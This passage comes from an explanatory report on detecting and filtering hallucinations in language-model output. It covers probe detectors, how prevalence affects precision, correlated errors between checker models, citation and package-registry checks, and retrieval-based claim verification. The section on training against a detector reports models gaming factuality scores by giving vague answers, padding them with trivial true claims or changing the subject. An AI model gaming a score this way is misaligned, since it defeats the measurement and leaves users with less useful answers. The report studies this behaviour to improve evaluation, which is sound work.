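SpikeScore averaged 0.75 to 0.79 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the best method that needed no training. Its lead over ICR Probe, another detector based on internal activity, was less than 0.01 on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, and about 0.04 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B.

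SpikeScore scored 0.76 to 0.85 on questions and source passages from RAGTruth after training only on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. SAPLMA scored 0.59 to 0.63 in the same test. SpikeScore could not have learned RAGTruth's task rule from CoQA's labels, though some tasks might still produce more spikes for reasons unrelated to errors.

Deng and colleagues also derive a minimum for how well SpikeScore separates false answers from true ones. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean for false answers was more than twice the mean for true answers, *μ*. The standard deviation for false answers was at most 2.5 times that for true answers, *σ*. If we pick one answer of each kind at random, the difference between their scores therefore has a mean above *μ* and a variance of at most (1 + 2.5²)*σ*², or 7.25*σ*². By Cantelli's inequality, which uses a quantity's mean and variance to limit how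 often it falls below zero, the false answer scores higher with a probability of at least

*μ*²/(*μ*² + 7.25*σ*²)

Since *σ* was at most 0.2*μ*, this comes to 0.775. That probability is the AUROC, but the result does not guarantee the same performance on a new dataset, because Deng and colleagues measured the means and standard deviations on their test data, and checking them elsewhere requires labelled answers. The bound also applies to a mixture of the five test datasets, but when Deng and colleagues averaged the scores on the separate datasets, three of the six averages for this model were slightly below 0.775.

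Part of SpikeScore's advantage comes from the conversation itself. Deng and colleagues replaced SAPLMA with perplexity, an untrained measure of how low a probability the model gave its own words. Spikes in perplexity scored 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for the perplexity of the first answer alone. The conversation also makes SpikeScore slow, because the model has to generate 19 more answers before the filter can check the first one.

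The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) avoid this delay by scoring each word or word fragment as the model writes it. Their training labels mark entities, such as people and products, as supported or hallucinated. In long answers, including medical ones, linear probes did far better than detectors based on the model's uncertainty. Probes that also added small trainable adjustments to the model's weights did better still. The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

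These probes also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, although their training labels covered only entities. A probe that had learned only which kinds of names tend to be false could not have done this. The result is consistent with the idea that different kinds of unreliable answers produce similar internal activity. But mathematical errors differ from missing facts, so the result does not show that the probes detect every kind of fabrication.

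### "This is false" and "I do not know this"

A probe might detect either of two signals. One is a conflict between a statement and information stored in the model, which amounts to "this is false". The other is a lack of stored information, which amounts to "I do not know this". They reveal different errors:

| Why the answer is wrong | Could "this is false" reveal it? | Could "I do not know this" reveal it? |
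|---|---|---|
| The model stored the right fact but gave a different answer | Yes | No |
| The model stored nothing on the point and guessed | No | Yes |
| The model stored a falsehood as fact | No | No |

The second row covers invented facts. Suppose Kalai's birthday is in neither a model's training data nor the prompt. The model's activations depend on its weights and the text it processes, so they contain no information about which date is correct. The earlier calculation for text classifiers applies to probes too. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, any probe that scores all 365 dates for Kalai will have an AUROC of 0.5, however many activations it uses.

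If a model processes names it has little information about differently from names it has a lot about, a probe can learn that difference from other people's names. The probe could then flag 3 July, 15 June and 1 January without the true date or a label for any claim about Kalai.

It would also flag lucky guesses. These are rare for birthdays, but a model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right. A filter that blocked every guess would block those correct answers too.

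A model can also store a false claim. If many web pages gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, the model could learn that date in the same way as a true one. It would then have a stored date for his birthday, and its answer would match that date.

Some evidence for this comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The classifier that measures variation in activations across ten answers had an AUROC of 0.27, so it usually ranked true answers as more suspicious than false ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model repeats confidently, which produce little variation. The model's probabilities for its own words were nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.54.

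Other probes did better on the same questions. SAPLMA scored 0.75 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests and 0.75 to 0.86 in those by Li and colleagues. This may be because models often learn both a misconception and its correction, so a model that repeats a myth may still have stored the information that it is false. Such an error belongs in the first row of the table. A probe cannot use a correction that the model never learned. The probes had also trained on other TruthfulQA questions, and the text-similarity check scored 0.69 on those questions, so wording could explain part of the result.

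The signal for missing information may also be incomplete. Guo and Li's proof, described earlier, implies that a model with limited memory may assign some false claims the same high confidence as true ones, even if those claims never appeared in its training data. The model's confidence would not reveal these errors, though a probe might find some other difference in the activations.

The test described earlier, which scores right and wrong answers to the same question, can also show which signal a probe uses. A probe that detects only that the model lacks information would score both answers about equally. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend building detectors for specific kinds of hallucination rather than one for all kinds. They suggest, for example, testing whether the model has information about a particular person or thing. This would target made-up claims about obscure people, and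 the probe wouldn't need to detect whether a claim is true.

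## Missed errors, false alarms and what a filter does to overall accuracy

A detector's AUROC does not show how many false claims a filter will miss or how many true ones it will block, because those numbers also depend on the threshold and on how often the model is wrong. A detector that does well in a test can still make a poor filter for a model that is usually right.

### Calculating the error rate after filtering

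Three numbers are enough to work out what a filter does: the share of claims that are false (*b*), the recall (*r*) and the false alarm rate (*f*). The false claims that the filter flags make up a share *br* of the model's output, and the true claims that it flags make up a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the filter deletes everything it flags, the false claims left over are a share *b*(1 − *r*) of the original output, and the true ones are (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). So the error rate after filtering is:

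remaining error rate = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and the filter has a false alarm rate of 10%. Its recall is 80% on the kinds of falsehood it was built to catch but only 20% on novel ones. The table shows the result if all the false claims are of one kind or the other:

| | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
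| False claims caught | 400 | 100 |
| False claims missed | 100 | 400 |
| True claims blocked | 950 | 950 |
| True claims passed | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Precision | 30% | 10% |
| Remaining error rate | 1.2% | 4.5% |

When the false claims are new, the filter blocks just as many true claims but barely reduces the error rate. Real output would contain both known and new false claims. If 70% of the false claims were new, as in the earlier log example, the filter would catch 190 of the 500. Its precision would be 17%, and the remaining error rate would be 3.5%.

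A filter reduces the error rate only if its recall is higher than its false alarm rate. If both were 10%, a filter checking 10,000 claims, 500 of them false, would delete 50 false claims and 950 true ones. That would leave 450 false claims among 9,000, so the error rate would still be 5%.

Even the better filter in the table makes more wrong decisions than no filter. It is right about 8,950 of the 10,000 claims, while passing every claim would be right for 9,500. The text that gets through is more accurate, but the filter removes 950 true claims along with 400 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 2.4 times as much harm as the loss of a true one. With a recall of 20%, it would have to do 9.5 times as much. A wrong drug dose might do enough harm to justify filtering in either case, but a wrong film date probably would not.

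### Test sets with too many hallucinations

Many test sets contain a far higher proportion of hallucinations than ordinary output, which makes precision look better than it will be in use. If half of the 10,000 claims were false, the filter with 80% recall would catch 4,000 of them and block 500 true ones, for a precision of 89% instead of 30%. Even the filter with 20% recall would have a precision of 67%.

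*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with a detector from another field. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which 100% and 82% of the items were real cases of what it was built to detect. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% were real cases, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula above. The 95.5% average was also inflated, because the detector could not raise a false alarm on the dataset that contained only real cases.

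The same problem affects tools that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested such tools on sets where 54% to 62% of the references were hallucinated, but they consider about 2% realistic for conference papers. The table shows three of the language models they tested, which had to judge references without looking anything up. The last three columns are calculated using the formulas.

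| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% | Remaining error rate at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 10% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% | 0.6% |

Gemini has the highest precision, but it misses half of the fake references. Claude misses far fewer but raises about 158 false alarms per 1,000 references, compared with 49 for Gemini. Which of the two is better depends on how many flags people have time to check. DeepSeek's recall is almost the same as Claude's, but it also flags most of the real references, so its flags are very weak evidence that a reference is fake.

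### Long answers

A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in many answers. Suppose each answer contains 20 claims, 5% of claims are false, and the errors are independent. Then 64% of answers contain at least one false claim. The filter with 80% recall reduces that to 18%, but the one with 20% recall reduces it only to 56%. Real errors tend to cluster in answers on difficult subjects, so fewer answers would contain any, but those that did would contain more.

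False alarms also add up. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a filter that blocks the whole answer whenever it flags a claim would block 88% of error-free 20-claim answers. Deleting only the flagged claims would remove less, but an answer would still lose an average of 1.9 true claims.

Some models make far more errors than this. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B write long answers to questions from six test sets. An automatic checker searched the web for evidence and found no support for an average of 22.1 claims per answer. If all of these were false, a filter with 80% recall would miss four or five in each answer, and one with 20% recall would miss almost 18.

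### A detector that found every known error

*HalluPeer* tested detectors on real mistakes at their natural frequency in peer reviews of scientific papers. It counts a reviewer's claim as a hallucination if the paper under review does not support it. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on reviews from one conference into which a language model had inserted errors. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews from another conference, without using a detector, and found hallucinations in 20 of them. People wrote these real reviews, so the test shows whether training on artificial errors helps detect real human errors, but not whether it helps detect those a language model makes.

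| Detector | Errors found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained detector found all 20 known errors, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. It would be useful for choosing which reviews a person should check, because it narrowed 1,161 reviews to 272. As an automatic filter, it would block more than 12 good reviews for every bad one. Training removed 85 false alarms and helped the detector find one more error.

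On artificial errors in reviews from the same conference, the trained detector had 87% precision and 85% recall. If half of those reviews contained inserted errors, its false alarm rate was about 13%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be only about 10% at the real error frequency of 1.7%. Precision therefore fell from 87% to 7% mostly because real errors are rare, and the higher false alarm rate on real reviews accounts for the rest of the fall.

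A sample of 20 errors is too small to show that the detector finds them all. Its true recall could be as low as about 83%, and the experts may have missed some errors. The low precision is more certain, because in a separate check of 200 flags from a larger set of reviews, experts confirmed only 11, or 5.5%. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had accurately repeated exaggerated claims from the papers.

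The detector also performed about as well when other models wrote the artificial errors. Its F1 on whole reviews was 0.89 when Qwen inserted them, 0.88 with Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.89 with Llama 3.3 70B, so it is unlikely that the detector was just recognizing Qwen's style. But all three models followed the same instructions about what kinds of error to insert, so the test does not show how well the detector would find new kinds.

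Claude's result shows that a high false alarm rate is not inevitable. Used as a filter, Claude would have reduced the share of reviews with known errors from 1.7% to 0.3% and blocked only three good ones. In this task the paper under review contains the evidence, so a capable model can check each claim against it. Without that evidence, a checking model has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may have learned the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

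### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If the model that writes an answer and the model that checks it have both learned the false claim that Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July, the checker will pass it. Researchers call this correlated error. Because of it, a checker's recall on falsehoods in general can overstate its recall on a particular model's falsehoods.

Different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the models were closely related, which raises the averages, but nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. More accurate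 models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

This also skewed grades when one model's answers served as the answer key. Weaker models scored too high because the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and stronger models scored too low because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A filter built this way would miss errors that both models shared and raise false alarms where only the other model was right.

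Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models agree on wrong answers, because one wrong option may be especially plausible. Models also invent some of the same things in free-form output. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that in Rust code, 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the effect on checking. If one model accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and another accepts *p*₂, the share that both accept is

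*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%, so the checker catches 95% of the claims that the first model gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average for the models' answers in one of their comparisons, both accept 2.1% and the checker catches only 79%. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the checker accepts, the checker catches just half.

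Choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. Gorbett and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on 15 open models and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. The rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, and 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them with the other. Errors were less correlated across families, but the models' individual error rates affected these rates at least as much. The models all judged a fixed set of claims, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

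An operator can find some shared errors without labelled data by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But if both accept the first and reject the second, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find shared errors. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but about 0.65 on unfamiliar ones.

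Adding more checkers has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

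### Training a model to satisfy a detector

Developers can also use a detector's score during training, so that the model makes fewer errors before filtering. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn to raise its score without becoming more useful.

A model can raise its factual score by saying less, since an answer with a single safe fact can score perfectly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Padding can also raise the score. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that penalizing the share of false claims encourages a model to add true but unimportant statements, which lowers the share without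 correcting any false claims.

Chen and colleagues found a third way, in which the model changes the subject. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They later trained Llama 3.1 8B with several scoring rules. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

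| What the score rewarded | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding answers only for having supported claims made them less relevant but not less detailed. The scoring formula may explain why they did not lose detail. It divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so an answer with one supported claim and no others scored only 0.50, while an answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim scored 0.90. Rewarding detail as well produced the best factual scores, but those answers were the least popular.

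The last row shows that training against a detector can reduce errors without making answers shorter or vaguer if the score also measures whether they are useful. In that case, the score included a reward for answers that a model judged better than the original model's. Unsupported claims fell by half, supported claims rose by 23%, and GPT-4o slightly preferred the new answers.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the training scores and the final evaluation both came from checkers that used the same general method of searching the web for support, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Chen and colleagues did use different models for the two checkers, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned the quirks of one.

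Training against a detector can also make that detector less useful as a filter. Suppose the model with 500 false claims in 10,000 learns to make true claims in place of 300 of the 400 that the detector catches, but still makes the 100 that it misses. The model's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the detector now catches only 100 of the 200 remaining false claims, so its recall falls from 80% to 50%. The same 100 errors get through the filter as before. If the false alarm rate is still 10%, the error rate after filtering is 1.1%, almost the same as the 1.2% before training.

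## Checks against complete records: citations, quotations and software packages

A list of false claims is never complete, because a model can always invent another. For some kinds of items, though, people keep nearly complete lists of the genuine ones. The Python Package Index (PyPI), for example, lists the packages that Python's standard installer can fetch by name. If a model names a package that is not in the index, a filter can reject it even if nobody has invented that name before.

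The meaning of a reference's absence from a list depends on what the list contains. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are fake and a blocklist contains six of them. A reference not on the blocklist still has a 1.4% chance of being fake, compared with 2% before the check. But if a record contains every real publication, any reference missing from it must be fake. Database researchers call this reasoning the closed-world assumption.

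Even small gaps in the record make the check much less reliable. If the record lacks 1% of real publications, about ten real references will be missing along with the 20 fakes, so a missing reference has a 67% chance of being fake. If the record lacks 5%, that chance falls to 29%.

### How to check a citation

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, and Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe checkers that work in roughly the same way:

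1. Extract: software finds the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, venue, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
2. Normalise: it removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and punctuation.
3. Look up: it searches bibliographic databases for the reference, and then the open web if they have no match.
4. Compare: it compares the reference with the closest record it found. Xu's team compares only titles, while Li's system, CiteTracer, also compares authors, year and other fields.

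Real titles often contain typos or scanning errors, so checkers measure similarity instead of requiring an exact match:

similarity = 1 − *d*/*L*

Here *d* is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. Xu and colleagues accept a title if its similarity to a real one is above 0.9. Only 0.4% of citations in real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that language models generated on request.

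Changing "Why Language Models Hallucinate" to "How Language Models Hallucinate" takes three substitutions in 31 characters, for a similarity of 0.903. If a model made up the second title, this check would accept it. Comparing the authors would expose the fake if the listed names were also wrong. If the authors and year were right, the entry might be better described as a real paper with a misquoted title. Kim and colleagues found that which checker ranks first depends on whether such inaccurate references to real works are counted.

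A title check can also miss errors elsewhere in a reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found a reference with a real title and the correct venue but none of the right authors. Checking only whether a DOI exists is weaker still, and caught 22% of the hallucinated references in the test by Kim and colleagues. It cannot test a reference without a DOI, and it accepts a real DOI that belongs to a different work.

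### Invented references in conference papers

Several audits have looked for invented references in papers on AI and related fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses the detection company GPTZero's scan of papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The figure for ICLR, another machine learning conference, combines the number of submissions in ICLR's retrospective (2026) with the number of rejected papers in *Source or It Didn't Happen*.

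| Papers checked | Share with an invented reference | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 7,236 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.28% | Sakai and colleagues |
| 10,606 at the same conferences, 2025 | 2.59% | Sakai and colleagues |
| 56,381 on AI and security, 2020–2025 | 1.1% (1.6% in 2025) | Xu and colleagues |
| 4,841 accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |
| 19,525 submitted to ICLR 2026 | 3.3% | ICLR |

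The ICLR figure covers submissions, while the others cover papers that had passed review. ACL found invented references in over 100 more papers it had accepted for its 2026 conference.

People checked the software's flags by hand and found that most were wrong. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of the 2,950 papers their software had flagged. The share was 5% among papers with a single flag and 77% among papers with four or more. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were invalid. At ICLR, the software flagged real papers whose non-English titles had been translated, and at least three people reviewed every flagged paper.

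These audits do not measure recall, because nobody checked all the references that the software passed. CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 known fakes from rejected conference submissions. But conference chairs had already found those fakes, mostly with a similar lookup system, so the test left out fakes that such systems tend to miss. It also contained no real references, so it could not measure false alarms.

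Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. RefChecker had the highest recall, catching 32 of the 33 problematic references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest good references, 20, but caught only 18 problematic ones, among the lowest recalls of the five. The sample is small, but every tool flagged at least 28% of the good references, which rules out automatic blocking.

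Giving a language model access to databases doesn't necessarily solve this. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look references up, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Kim's team got much better results by running a fixed lookup program first and sending only the uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. That combination had a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 3.7%, which the team treats as an upper bound on performance because they developed the lookup program alongside the test. Even with those rates, if 2% of references were fakes, only 35% of the references it flagged would be fake.

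### Errors made by the checker

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original software had read the references from PDF files, where a DOI sometimes ran into the text after it, so the lookup failed. None of the 939 supposed phantom citations was fake. A better check automatically verified 652 as real works, and another 208 matched no reference at all and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

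İlter then read the reference lists from the papers' source files and found 13 fakes among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. Nine of them mixed real and invented details. One gave the correct identifier for a real paper, *Self-Refine*, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up that identifier would seem to confirm the reference. Software that compared author lists flagged only two of the nine. For five others, it couldn't find the real paper from the altered title, so it had no author list to compare.

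The new audit also distinguished between references that were missing from the databases and references it had failed to check. A filter needs to do the same, because an offline database returns no match even for real references.

Even a working search misses real publications. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references, and their first search matched 95.1%. Many of the rest were websites or badly extracted titles. Some real references still had no match after further searches, so they compared the unmatched rate with the rate before language models were widely used and attributed only the increase to hallucination. They estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. A filter could not use this method, which corrects for gaps in the record but does not identify which references are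 fake.

### Court cases

A citation to a court case usually gives the volume and page where the decision is printed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026). A checker would turn to page 920 in volume 171 of the Federal Reporter's fourth series and compare the case name, court and year. The checker needs all of these details because a model can give an invented case the volume and page number of a real one. Some real decisions never appear in a printed volume, so the checker also has to search court records and legal databases before treating a case as invented.

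Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in cases where AI produced hallucinated content, typically fake citations. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 4 June 2026 it had 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

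In the United States, decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's count from the same database. These numbers do not give an error rate, because the database leaves out fakes that no court noticed and nobody has counted how many filings courts checked. Some of the increase may be because judges and opposing lawyers now look for fakes.

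### Quotations

A document is a complete record of its own words, so a filter can check any quotation that a model attributes to it. The filter can standardize punctuation and line breaks, allow for marked omissions, and search the document for the quotation. If the words are not there, the quotation is wrong, whether the model or someone else invented it.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Eugene Volokh argues that a company might be negligent if it does not check that its AI's quotations exist in the training data. Unlike his proposal to block falsehoods after a complaint, this check would not depend on a complaint. In many of his own tests, most of the quotations were incorrect. If checking proves infeasible, he suggests that the program stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals. That would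 remove a sign that the words are real, but a false accusation could still appear as a paraphrase.

Volokh also considers an argument against holding AI companies liable for negligence. A reporter can take extra care over the facts of one story, but an AI company might not be able to do so for every output. He treats this argument as strongest against negligence claims that go beyond a failure to check quotations or web addresses. That exception makes sense because a program can search for an exact quotation or address without judging whether a person committed a crime.

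However, the training data is not a complete record of what people have said. A filter that relied on it would flag a genuine remark from yesterday's press conference or a new translation of an old speech. It could also pass a line from a novel that the model had attributed to a politician, unless it checked the speaker as well as the words.

Checking web addresses poses a similar problem, because a dead link may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate dead links from addresses that never existed.

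### Software packages

Packages have the most complete records, because an installer normally fetches them from the registry itself. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and collected 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in the answers were invented. On the same questions, commercial models from 2023 and 2024 had averaged 5.2%, and open models had averaged 21.7%.

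The check looks up each name in the package registry. A reply with HTTP status code 200 means the package exists, 404 means it does not, and anything else counts as unknown. Churilov used two methods for each registry and repeated them at least 12 hours later, counting a name as absent only if all four replies indicated that it was.

The five models generated 2,282 different fake package names, only 104 of which came from all five. A blocklist of one model's fake names would therefore miss many of another model's, while checking names against the registry works equally well on all of them.

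Churilov's earlier results were too high, partly because they relied on package lists from 2025 that lacked newer packages. The checks also counted some correct code as wrong. For example, Python programmers use the image library Pillow by writing "import PIL", so a checker that looks only for a package called PIL tests the wrong name. A checker needs a table that links import names to packages.

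More seriously, somebody can register an invented name. Attackers can ask a model for code, collect the package names it makes up, and upload malware under those names, a tactic known as slopsquatting. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. A registry check would now pass any of those names that are still registered. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

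Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the names their detector flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. To catch these, they added a classifier that uses ten features of the name and its registry entry. A filter could also reject very new packages or accept only those a company has approved. Either rule would block some legitimate packages, but an approved list would stop an attacker from making a name acceptable just by registering it.

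### Why few claims have such a record

An existence check works only if the filter can search a complete record of genuine items. The credits of *Titanic* list its main cast, so a filter can reject the claim that Brad Pitt starred in it. Governments also record births, but those records are often closed to the public, so a filter could not use them to check Adam Kalai's birthday.

No complete record covers most events. No register lists everything that Robby Starbuck has done, so a filter cannot treat the absence of a news report as proof that he never shot a man in the leg. Many other claims, such as why a company failed or whether a drug dose is safe for a particular patient, do not concern whether something exists. To check them, somebody has to find and interpret evidence.

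A model can cite a real paper, with every detail of the citation correct, for a finding that the paper does not contain. A check that only confirms the paper exists will not catch this error.

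## Checking answers against retrieved sources

To catch a false claim attached to a real citation, a filter has to compare the claim with the source's contents. It usually has to find the source first, a step called retrieval. A system can retrieve sources before or after the model writes an answer.

Retrieved sources are more often used to write an answer than to check it afterward. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents or the open web and adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give the example of a question about the year of a court decision. If the case is obscure, the model may have learned little about it and can produce a plausible but wrong year. With RAG, software looks up the case in a legal database and gives the record to the model.

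RAG also helps with facts that changed after training. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, an American rule about deferring to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled that doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended.

RAG makes a correct answer more likely but does not check it, so the model can still misread a document or add something that no document contains. Software can check the answer after the model writes it by retrieving evidence on each claim and comparing the two. Only this later check is an output filter, and a system can use it together with RAG. Grounding checks such as those from Google, AWS and Microsoft cannot make up for a poor first search if they receive only the documents that the model used.

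### Checking one answer step by step

*Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers and describes a series of stages that include detecting claims, retrieving evidence and verifying the claims against it. The following example adapts a mistake that Magesh and colleagues found in a legal research tool's answer. Suppose a model writes: "*Obergefell v. Hodges* legalized same-sex marriage throughout the United States in 2015. Justice Ginsburg dissented. She first read the case papers on a train."

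1. Split the answer into claims. There are four: the decision legalized same-sex marriage throughout the country, it came in 2015, Ginsburg dissented, and she first read the papers on a train.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "Justice Ginsburg dissented" becomes "Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*". Without the name of the case, a search would find other cases in which she did dissent, and the filter might pass the claim.
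3. Search for evidence. The filter turns each claim into a query and retrieves a few passages. For the claim about the dissent, the most useful passage is the part of the decision that lists how each justice voted.
4. Judge entailment. The decision lists Ginsburg among the justices who joined the majority, which contradicts the claim that she dissented. It supports the claims about marriage and the year. None of the passages mentions a train.
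5. Combine the verdicts. The evidence supports two claims, contradicts one and leaves one unsettled. A score based on the share of supported claims would be 50%, while a stricter rule would reject the whole answer because of the contradiction. A filter that can edit might delete the sentence about the dissent and put a warning on the one about the train.

Claim verification gets around the limits of claim-only classifiers by fetching evidence about a particular claim after the model has made it. The filter can therefore catch an error that nobody has made before. For example, a list of the votes in a Supreme Court case settles claims about how any of the nine justices voted. If Justice Scalia dissented and Justice Kagan did not, the list would expose a false claim about either vote.

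The filter still needs the general skill of judging whether one text supports another. It can learn this from examples on other subjects, although Huang and Lane found that trained checkers perform worse on unfamiliar data. Searching also takes time, because each claim in a long answer may need its own search.

### A test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested whether RAG had solved hallucination in commercial legal research tools, as some sellers suggested. They prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption.

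Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. Researchers with legal training graded the answers by hand, and another grader agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool gave no relevant answer, or gave a correct one without citing sources for its main points. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

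| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | About half |

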